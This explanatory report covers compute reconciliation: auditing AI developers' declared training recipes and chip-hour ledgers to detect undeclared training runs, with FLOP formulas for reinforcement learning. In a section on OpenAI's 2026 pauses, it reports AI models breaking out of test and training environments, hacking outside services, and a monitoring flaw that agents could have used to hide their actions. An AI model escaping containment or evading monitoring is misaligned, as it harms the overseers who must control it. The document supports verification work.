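# Checking declared AI training recipes against the compute actually used

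## What a compute reconciliation compares, and what it can show

A compute reconciliation is an audit of how an AI developer used its chips. The developer provides a declared recipe of how it trained a model, which lists the model's size, the stages of training, the length of each stage and the hardware. An auditor calculates from the recipe how much computing the training should have taken, and compares that with how much the chips actually did.

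The check is useful where a rule permits some AI systems and forbids others. Suppose a government or treaty allows a developer to build only tools and narrow systems, such as a program that proves theorems. It forbids training a general autonomous agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting on its own across many kinds of task. The developer could train the theorem prover openly and the agent secretly in the same building. But large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a chip-hour spent on one job is not available for another. A secret run must therefore use chip-hours that someone's accounts would otherwise show as available for other work.

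### How training uses chips

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software shifts the weights a little towards the right answers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large model. Post-training is everything that follows. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning, which runs as a loop:

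1. The model attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each. One attempt is a rollout.
2. A program or another model scores each rollout, for instance by running tests on the code it contains. The score is the reward.
3. The training software updates the weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The loop then starts again with the new weights. If the task is to fix a faulty program and three of eight rollouts pass the tests, the update makes the model slightly more likely to do what it did in those three. Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same loop to tasks that take many steps, which the model completes by using tools or acting in an environment such as a simulated office computer.

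Auditors can measure compute in FLOP or in chip-hours. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and a run's total is a count, not a speed. A chip-hour is one AI accelerator occupied for one hour, regardless of how much arithmetic it does. A run can use many chip-hours but relatively few FLOP, because a chip waiting for a slow test to finish still adds chip-hours while doing almost no arithmetic.

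Training also differs from inference, which is running a model to get its output. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the chip pushes tokens through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the result, and then updates the weights. Reinforcement learning blurs this division because generating rollouts is inference, and uses the same kind of arithmetic as answering a customer. Generation can take much of the chip time in a reinforcement-learning run, so an inspector who looked only for backward passes could miss most of the run.

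### One run, and the whole facility

For any facility and any period, the following has to hold:

total capacity = declared training + declared inference + experiments + idle time + unexplained remainder

Total capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The remainder is whatever is left once the auditor has filled in the other lines, so the equation always balances, and the interest lies in how large the remainder is. An invented facility with 10,000 chips, over a month of 720 hours, might look like this:

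| Line | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Declared training | 3,400,000 |
| Declared inference | 2,300,000 |
| Experiments | 700,000 |
| Idle time, including repairs | 600,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 200,000 |
| Total capacity | 7,200,000 |

The remainder of 200,000 chip-hours is just under 3% of capacity, or about 278 chips running all month. If the smallest forbidden run worth worrying about needs a million chip-hours, the remainder is too small for it. But this holds only for one month at one site, since the same remainder over five months, or at five sites, would add up to a million chip-hours.

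It also depends on the other four lines being right. If the facility served only 1.8 million chip-hours of real inference and declared 2.3 million, half a million chip-hours have gone missing without any change in the remainder. So a small remainder is reassuring only if someone has also tested the declared lines. (A verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company publishes how it divides its compute and an outsider confirms the shares, has the same weakness if the outsider checks only that the shares add up.)

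This is why the auditor needs a separate check on whether each declared run used the amount of compute its recipe requires. The auditor calculates the expected compute and subtracts it from the compute measured through records or instruments such as power meters. The difference is the discrepancy. If the recipe in the table accounts for 2.4 million chip-hours and the run took 3.4 million, the extra million may be due to waste, failed hardware, or a second model trained under the first one's name. A run that used much less compute than its recipe requires suggests that the recipe is false or that part of the work took place somewhere else.

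Neither check can replace the other. A perfect match between one run and its recipe is no evidence about how the facility's other chips were used, and an account that assigns every chip-hour in the facility to some line may still contain false assignments.

### The verification scheme around the check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed design for enforcing AI rules through records of chip use. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would sample chips and check that each snapshot could have come from a declared transcript, while supply-chain monitoring would keep anyone from stockpiling uncounted chips. Proving which runs did happen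 would help show that no forbidden run had. A reconciliation uses the same logic but compares amounts of compute rather than the contents of chips' memory.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the version closest to the balance above, which they call "compute accounting". A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier tests whether the registry is correct, for instance by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is hard to make for most ways of classifying what chips are doing. They concentrate on pre-training and say only that agreements may in future have to deal with inference or post-training, both of which reinforcement learning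 involves.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to establish that declared uses of compute are accurate, that known data centres contain no undeclared uses, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The run-level check helps with the first of these goals and the facility-level balance with the second. Neither can detect hidden data centres, because an auditor can't account for the compute of a facility they don't know about. For that problem, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret sites, partly because distributed training lets many smaller data centres work as one.

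In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the verifier must confirm both that the declarations are accurate and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule demands. Adding up chip-hours doesn't help with the second task, which requires testing the model and inspecting the data and code.

Baker and colleagues describe a system in which physically secured chips re-run samples of declared work while sensors such as power meters check that the declared work accounts for the total compute used. They judge that operators could fit it to existing hardware, but list unsolved problems, including how to predict the best utilization a given workload could reach on a given cluster. Without that prediction, an auditor cannot tell an inefficient run from a padded one. They also limit their scope to thousands of chips running for multiple months, and Shavit similarly acknowledges that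 his system would not detect small-scale training.

### Equal compute can train different things

The main limit of the method is that the amount of compute does not show what the developer rewarded. Two reinforcement-learning runs use the same FLOP for generation and updating if they start from the same model, generate the same number of rollouts of the same length and make the same number of updates. One could reward correct answers to mathematics problems and produce a mathematics solver, while the other rewards completing computer tasks on somebody's behalf and moves the model towards being an agent. Shavit made the general point in 2023 that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data.

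In practice there would be some outward differences. An agent's rollouts pause while tools respond, and the environments need ordinary processors as well as AI chips. These signs may help an auditor decide where to look, but they are weak evidence against a developer who is trying to cheat. A permitted coding tool also has to run programs and wait for results, and a developer can declare very long mathematics rollouts to hide long rollouts of another kind.

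A tight reconciliation can limit how much undeclared training could have happened. If every declared run used the compute it should have and little is left unaccounted for, a developer has little room for a large extra run at that site. Its remaining option is to hide the forbidden training inside a declared run by changing the tasks or the reward while keeping the quantities the same. This helps inspectors, because it gives them a finite list of runs to examine. They can re-run samples, read the scoring code and test the finished model.

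### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies have begun to make public claims that a compute accountant could in principle be asked to confirm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at that date, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

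To test this claim, an accountant would need to check particular lines in the balance. For two weeks, the runs on certain models should have made no weight updates, and the chips they would have used should appear under smaller runs, evaluations, serving customers or idle time. Looking for a drop in total use would not work, because chips freed from one run can be used for another and the total might hardly change. The accountant would also need to know when the pause began and ended, which models it covered, which runs were in progress before it, and what "smaller-scale" meant in chip-hours. OpenAI's post gives the length of the pause and the kinds of work it affected, but no start or end date and no figures in chip-hours.

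Evaluations complicate this comparison. An evaluation that gives a model tasks and grades its attempts performs the generating and scoring steps of the reinforcement-learning loop without the update. A developer could store the graded rollouts and train on them after the pause. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this, but a record of chip-hours alone would not rule it out.

The same post shows how easily honest work can produce a gap. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. If we treat compute and chip-hours as interchangeable, a million chip-hours of monitored inference in the invented facility above would add 200,000 chip-hours of monitoring, which equals the facility's entire unexplained remainder.

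Outsiders doubted the August claim at once. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected some of their comments. Some people asked what evidence anyone outside the company could see, and one wondered whether a safety pause might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Reconciliation could provide at least some of that evidence, but it can't show why a run was paused, because the chips stop in the same way whatever the reason.

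OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by September, but paused again after a model used a configuration error on 20 September to get out of its closed training environment and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Reinforcement learning and internal inference on those models resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but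 they had not verified the fixes. An accountant relying on the company's own activity logs would have to ask whether those logs have similar gaps.

Anthropic then made a claim that is harder to check. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). UA.News reported that smaller internal research continued. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. It did accept that there had been some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

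With good records, an accountant could confirm that no run of pre-training size took place at Anthropic's known facilities before January. Whether one would otherwise have started in November depends on the company's plans, which can't be determined from compute records. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, evaluators have now begun work inside Anthropic. They might be able to find the original start date in its planning documents, if their access extends that far.

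## Deciding which compute counts and in what unit

Two auditors can read the same logs correctly and still report totals that differ by a factor of hundreds if they count different activities as part of the run. Before comparing figures, the auditor and the developer need to agree on whose chips are in scope, when the run started and ended, which activities belong to it, what unit to use, and how to add up hours from different kinds of chip.

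The count has to include compute that other companies use for the project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership, and also counts work the developer buys from outside. Otherwise a company could reduce its compute total by having a partner generate the rollouts.

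Most published counting rules serve a different purpose from reconciliation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A threshold rule like this can exclude an activity from the total, but power meters and chip logs still record the work. If the expected compute leaves out an activity and the measured compute includes it, even an honestly declared run will show a discrepancy. The auditor has to draw the same boundary on both sides and record anything outside it on another line of the facility's balance.

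### Where the counting rules disagree

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024. Casper and colleagues, who criticise the guidelines, say the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation (repeating part of a forward pass to save memory) and discarded branches (versions of the model that the developer trained and then abandoned).

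The AI Act defines which compute counts by its purpose, and its explanatory text covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission issued guidelines on the scope of developers' obligations in 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sharper test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study, done for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not represent Commission policy.

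Casper and colleagues count all the technical work that a developer does on a project, whether or not it contributed directly to the final model. They exempt open resources that the developer got for free and work done only to reduce risks to society.

The table shows how the two tests treat the items that matter most in reinforcement learning. Some entries in the middle column apply the two questions to cases that Erben and colleagues do not discuss.

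| Item | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts used in an update | Count | Count |
| Rollouts generated and discarded | Unclear | Count |
| Scoring by another model | Unclear | Count |
| Synthetic data | Count only if it depends on the model's current state | Count, unless free and open |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count, unless free and open |
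| Evaluations | Leave out | Count, unless only for safety |
| Failed runs | Leave out | Count |

Including rollouts can greatly increase a compute total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move of self-play took about 54 trillion FLOP, while training on that move took about 0.1 trillion. Counting both gives a total about 540 times as large as counting only the weight updates. Erben and colleagues include the self-play because the moves came from the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

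Discarded rollouts are harder to classify under their test. If all eight attempts at a task get the same score, a method that learns by comparing them learns nothing, and the developer may throw them away. Those attempts depended on the model's current state but were never inputs to an update. Generating them took the same chip time whether or not they were used, so a recipe declared for reconciliation should give the number of rollouts generated as well as the number used. A developer that generated ten million rollouts and declared only the six million it trained on would understate its rollout generation by 40%.

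Scoring is also hard to classify. Erben and colleagues examine the training of Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. The developers collected answers from outside models and from the model they were improving, had another capable model grade them, and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues treat the answers and grades as largely reusable data, separate from the training, but they do count the games that AlphaGo Zero generated. One difference is that AlphaGo Zero kept producing games as it learned, while Tülu's answers were ready before that stage of training began. A developer facing a strict limit might therefore generate rollouts in large batches, store them, and call them a dataset. An auditor can avoid this dispute by listing generation and scoring separately, regardless of when they happened.

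### The distillation loophole

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can become much more capable with relatively little compute because the developer has already trained the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for V3, but it had improved the model by distillation from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and had not reported R1's costs when they wrote. They argue that leaving out the teacher's compute gives developers an incentive to move most of a project's compute into the teacher.

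Under the two-question test, compute counts if it is used to run the teacher to guide the student's updates, and Erben and colleagues list this kind of distillation among their examples. The teacher's own training fails both parts of the test, because it doesn't update the student's weights and may have finished before the student existed.

If a rule permits tools but forbids general agents, adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's would not be enough. A developer could declare a small theorem prover distilled from a large general agent, and every figure in the prover's recipe could be correct. The auditor needs to treat the teacher as a separate model with its own declared recipe and find out when it was trained, which may be well before the period under audit.

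Casper and colleagues exclude teacher and starting models that a developer downloads for free, partly because nobody may know how much compute went into training them. They note that a developer could abuse this exception by openly releasing its own half-finished model and then leaving that model's training out of the count. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the new project began. In a reconciliation, the recipe should always name the starting model, even when its compute is counted in somebody else's total.

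Small exclusions also matter more for checking a recipe than for applying a threshold. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed reporting of activities that together use less than 20% of training compute. They reason that thresholds work in factors of ten, so an error of that size rarely changes the outcome. But 20% of the 3.4 million chip-hours of declared training in the invented facility is 680,000 chip-hours, more than three times its unexplained remainder. Modest amounts of compute can also sometimes change a model a great deal. The same study cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. It seems better to itemise everything of any size, as Casper and colleagues also recommend, and calculate each regulator's preferred total from the items.

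### FLOP or chip-hours

The FLOP count stays roughly the same whichever chips the developer uses, but it leaves out the time that chips spend waiting. Chip-hours include that time, and operators already track them for scheduling and billing. But chip-hours don't reflect utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. If two jobs occupy the same chips for the same time, one at 20% utilization and the other at 40%, they use the same chip-hours, though the second does twice the arithmetic.

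Converting between the two introduces a lot of error. Erben and colleagues describe a parameter-based method, which uses the model's size and the number of tokens, and a hardware-based method, which uses the chips, their running time and their utilization. Across 23 pairs of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The suspicious run in the previous section took 3.4 million chip-hours instead of the expected 2.4 million, which is almost exactly the same factor. An auditor with the developer's internal records should be able to convert more accurately, but a large gap is not necessarily evidence of cheating.

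For legal thresholds, Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. Estimates of 10 and 14 units give about 11.8. This is a sensible way to get one number for a regulation, but an auditor shouldn't use it, because averaging removes the gap that a reconciliation is meant to examine. They also recommend comparing the two estimates for signs of undercounting. They note that hardware-based estimates usually include all computation, whatever its category, and so act as a ceiling.

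Number precision affects the two units differently. Chips can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and many can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Switching a training run from 16 to 8 bits leaves the count of operations unchanged but can nearly halve the chip-hours, though the saving is usually smaller because some of the work has to stay at higher precision. Suppose a developer declares a 16-bit run that should take a million chip-hours, but secretly runs it in 8 bits and finishes in 600,000. It can use the other 400,000 for undeclared work, and the total will still match the recipe. So the recipe has to declare the precision of each stage, and the auditor has to check it.

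Some chips do 8-bit work with integers, so counting only floating-point operations would miss that work. The ledger should also count equivalent integer operations and label them as integer.

### Converting between chips

A company may own several generations of chips from several makers, and some can do more computation per hour than others. The usual solution is to convert chip-hours into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, a common method that it attributes to Epoch AI. An hour on a chip with half the H100's peak rate would then count as half an H100-hour.

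A chip's ratio to the H100 depends on the precision. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but gets no faster at 8 bits counts as one H100 when rated at 16 bits, but only half of one when rated at 8. If the developer uses it for 16-bit training, using the 8-bit ratio would miss half of its work.

Peak arithmetic is also a poor guide to how fast a chip generates rollouts. The speed of producing text token by token often depends more on how quickly the chip can read the model's weights from memory. ChinaTalk acknowledges that its measure leaves out memory and software. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes memory and communication between chips in the comparison. Suppose a second invented chip has half the H100's arithmetic rate but reads memory just as fast. If memory is the bottleneck, 100,000 hours of generation on this chip produce about as many rollouts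 as 100,000 hours on an H100, but the ledger would show only 50,000 H100-equivalent hours. A developer could therefore hide part of a reinforcement-learning run by generating its rollouts on chips like this one.

No single ratio for converting between chip types suits both training and generation. The auditor can avoid most of the problem by keeping the original chip type and hours for every job, calculating the expected time on the chips the developer actually used, and converting only for the facility's total.

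### The ledger in the 2026 disclosure proposal

Checks like these need records of every job. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, published a design for such checks as part of a plan for slowing AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. Lifland, like Baker and colleagues, therefore wants auditors to look for hidden uses as well as check declared ones.

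A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out what companies would record. Every entry would have the GPU-hours (chip-hours, in the terms used here), the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | User | Other details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
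| External inference | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens, transcript, links to AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

The company would not keep transcripts where it has agreed to retain no customer data.

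This scheme counts rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A reinforcement-learning run is therefore split between R&D rows for the weight updates and internal inference rows for the rollouts. An auditor can try to join them by following the links between jobs. But only external inference has a field for whether the output feeds into training. Internal inference needs one at least as much, because it would help distinguish evaluations from rollouts. The sample database on Dean and Larsen's site includes an R&D job of 12,400 GPU-hours, with a script called "evals.py" and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". An auditor couldn't tell from that row alone whether the job was testing a model or generating its training data.

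The company then sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, using a mixture of AI and human classifiers. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down looks like this:

| Category | Share of compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer inference later used for training | 2% |
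| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

This allocation doesn't list internal inference separately. The company divides it between capabilities and safety work, so most rollouts would presumably count toward the 64% for capabilities R&D. In a companion blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) show the allocation after a slowdown, with capabilities R&D down to 19% and customer service up to 51%. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

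The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, along with its method, the ratios for converting chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If disguised capabilities work took up 10% of the compute in that category, and each draw were independent, the chance of picking at least one disguised project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If it took up 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Splitting the work into many small projects would not lower these odds, because selection is weighted by compute, but someone would still have to recognise a disguised project from its description.

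Capabilities R&D is the largest category and the least informative for this audit's rule, because it would include both a permitted theorem prover and a forbidden general agent. In the hypothetical facility with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, the category's 64% share is about 4.6 million chip-hours. Four secret runs of a million chip-hours each could fit within that total without making the published percentages inaccurate. The auditor would have to go back to the rows, group them into runs and ask for a declared recipe for each one.

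### Objections to the categories

*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier AI Futures Project proposal, acknowledges that regulators would find it very difficult to separate capabilities research from safety research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research is likely to be a mixture of the two. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the code and results of whatever they claim as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used compute claimed for safety work on capabilities instead would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The proposal also acknowledges that companies might keep their best production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

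Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that a precise classification is impossible, and would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work through as harmless. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities would be simple and hard to game, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies some compute for safety work, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Ignoring these activities is reasonable for slowing a company's overall progress, but less safe for a rule against one kind of model, since a short stage of training can sometimes add a lot of capability.

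Dean and Larsen similarly argue that the exact definition does not matter much, as long as companies cannot use internal non-capabilities compute for work that greatly improves capabilities. This is a fair statement of the goal, but the auditor still has to make the same difficult judgment about individual projects.

A company could also move the work to an outside firm. The AI Futures Project describes a firm using a company's publicly available model to generate rollouts or synthetic data, then selling the graded results back to the company. The company's compute ledger would record this as ordinary service to a customer. The project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data, and Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to state that the company is not evading the rules in this way. An auditor could not check that promise from a compute ledger, but could look for purchases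 in the company's financial accounts. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for money and compute partly because a developer that buys queries from an outside provider may not know how much compute they took, while an auditor can still check what it paid.

The company could also falsify the logs, since it writes them. Dean and Larsen want it to publish the figures through a channel that carries legal liability, such as its financial disclosures, and have an outside auditor verify them. They think their basic method would still be too weak to verify a slowdown, though they claim stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

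## Calculating how much compute a declared recipe needs

Once an auditor has grouped the ledger's rows into runs and obtained a declared recipe for each run, they can calculate the total arithmetic each recipe requires, in FLOP. Erben and colleagues describe this parameter-based method.

### FLOP per token

In a forward pass, the chip uses each active parameter about once per token, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. Because these are two operations, a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token, whether it is processing an input token or generating a new one. A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 60 billion FLOP per token.

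N has to be the number of active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so a model with 300 billion parameters might use 30 billion for each token. An auditor who used the larger number would expect the run to need ten times as much compute as it does, and the developer could hide nine more runs of the same size.

The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. For each weight, the chip does one multiplication and addition to find how that weight contributed to the error, and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. This adds 4N FLOP, so training on a token takes about 6N FLOP. For pre-training, the rest of the calculation is little more than multiplying this by the number of tokens. A model with 30 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

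Reinforcement learning also requires generating the tokens, at 2N each. It often needs scoring passes too, in which a model computes the probability it would have given each token in a finished rollout. This scoring is separate from the reward. Developers commonly run scoring passes for two reasons. One is to compare the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, called the reference model, and penalise it for drifting too far. The other is that the update may need the probabilities the model gave its tokens when it generated them, which many systems recalculate in a separate pass. Each scoring pass adds another 2N per token.

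Researchers do not all count the same passes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6N per token, with no separate term for generation. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) adds generation and gets about 8N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also includes a reference model and gets 10N, or 12N if the original probabilities need their own pass. Its figures are for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same task. Two people could therefore honestly report totals for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

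The choice of training method can change the count much more. PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. If the critic is as large as the main model, running and training it adds roughly another 8N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also tests evolution strategies, which try out slightly altered copies of the weights and use the rewards to decide how to change the originals. This method has no backward pass, so it needs only 2N per token and all of its arithmetic looks like inference.

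### What the recipe has to contain

If the model generates each rollout once and trains on it once, the total is:

expected FLOP = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × mean tokens per rollout × (2N + 2N × scoring passes + 6N)

In real runs the number of tokens often differs between generation and training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts them separately, charging 2N for every token in sampling and 6N for every token in an update. An auditor should do the same, and needs these fields in the recipe:

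| Field | Use in the calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model, active parameters, number and width of layers | N, and the cost of attention |
| Training method | Scoring passes, critic, presence of a backward pass |
| Steps, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, for each stage | Planned number of rollouts |
| Rollouts generated, including those discarded | Actual number of rollouts |
| Prompt tokens and generated tokens at each step | Mean length, and how it changed |
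| Tool calls, tokens returned by tools, and whether the software kept earlier context in memory | Cost of re-reading |
| Rollouts used in updates, and passes over each | Training tokens |
| Judge model's size, number of calls and tokens | Cost of the reward |
| Tests during training, with attempts and tokens | Cost of testing |
| Precision and hardware for each stage | Later conversion to chip-hours |

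The number of tokens is the easiest field to inflate. A developer that declares an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout but generates 8,000 could use a fifth of the run's expected compute for something else. The auditor can check the declared average by re-running a random sample of the declared work (sample re-execution). They would load saved weights from several points in the run, generate a few hundred rollouts from the declared prompts, and compare the average length with the developer's figure.

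### The example run

Suppose a developer declares that it used reinforcement learning to train a theorem prover. The numbers are invented. The model has 30 billion active parameters, and training lasts 2,000 steps. Each step uses 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, with an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout. The developer makes one scoring pass over each rollout and trains on it once.

This comes to about 16.4 million rollouts and 1.64 × 10^11 tokens.

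| Part of the run | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 60 billion | 9.8 × 10^21 |
| Scoring pass | 60 billion | 9.8 × 10^21 |
| Training | 180 billion | 2.95 × 10^22 |
| Total | 300 billion | 4.9 × 10^22 |

The total is a little under 3% of the compute in the pre-training example above. The proportion may be larger in other projects. In experiments with small models that learned chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning tends to grow with the overall budget.

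Generation is only 20% of the operations, but that share is a poor guide to how many chips it occupies. For instance, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used 16 of its 80 chips as trainers.

### Corrections to the basic estimate

The basic formula leaves out several things that real runs do. The table applies them to the example run one at a time, under assumptions explained below.

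| Change to the example run | Total FLOP | Multiple of basic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 4.9 × 10^22 | 1.0 |
| Include attention | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.1 |
| Re-read all context after every tool call | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| Discard half the rollouts without replacing them | 2.95 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| Discard half the rollouts and generate replacements | 5.9 × 10^22 | 1.2 |
| Train on every rollout twice | 7.9 × 10^22 | 1.6 |
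| Use a large judge model | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 |

**Attention.** The 2N rule counts only the arithmetic that involves weights. A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore treats compute per token as dependent on context length. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens operations per token to a forward pass.

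Suppose the theorem prover has 60 layers with a width of 6,400, which gives roughly 30 billion parameters. In a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the average token has 5,000 before it. Attention then takes about 7.7 billion FLOP per token, or 13% on top of the 60 billion for the weights. If rollouts were 100,000 tokens long, attention would take more compute than the weights. Some models limit how many earlier tokens attention covers, so the auditor needs to know the attention design.

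**Tool use.** An agent writes some text, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Software normally stores the intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. But these take up scarce memory, and the software may delete them while the agent waits for a tool. The model then has to process the whole conversation again. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) includes this repeated processing among the main overheads of tool-using rollouts.

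Reprocessing earlier tokens can greatly increase the compute a run needs. Suppose each 10,000-token rollout has 20 turns of 500 tokens. If the software deletes the whole cache after each turn, the model must reprocess 500 tokens before the second turn, 1,000 before the third, and 9,500 before the last. That adds 95,000 tokens per rollout. Generation, including this reprocessing, rises from 20% of the run's operations to 72%, and the total nearly triples.

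A dishonest developer could declare that its software re-read the full context at every call, keep the intermediate results in memory instead, and have 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP left over, almost enough for two more runs like the basic example. A log of tokens may not reveal this, because some logs count the full context at every call whether or not the chips processed it again. The auditor would need to check the generation software's settings and its record of how often it reused stored results.

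*Divergent Paths* (2026) shows how far a real agent's training can depart from the basic formula. For a model with about 8 billion parameters, it counted the compute used for both reading and writing during rollouts, and found that generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%. Since training takes three times as much compute per token, the model must have processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on. Discarded rollouts contributed to this ratio.

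**Discarded rollouts.** With GRPO, many developers drop a task's whole group of rollouts if all of them got the same score. If half the groups are dropped and the developer trains on the rest, scoring and training compute fall by half. If the developer instead keeps generating until it has 512 groups with differing scores, scoring and training compute stay the same but generation compute doubles. The same discard rate can therefore put the total at 0.6 or 1.2 times the basic estimate, so calculating it also requires knowing whether the developer replaces dropped groups.

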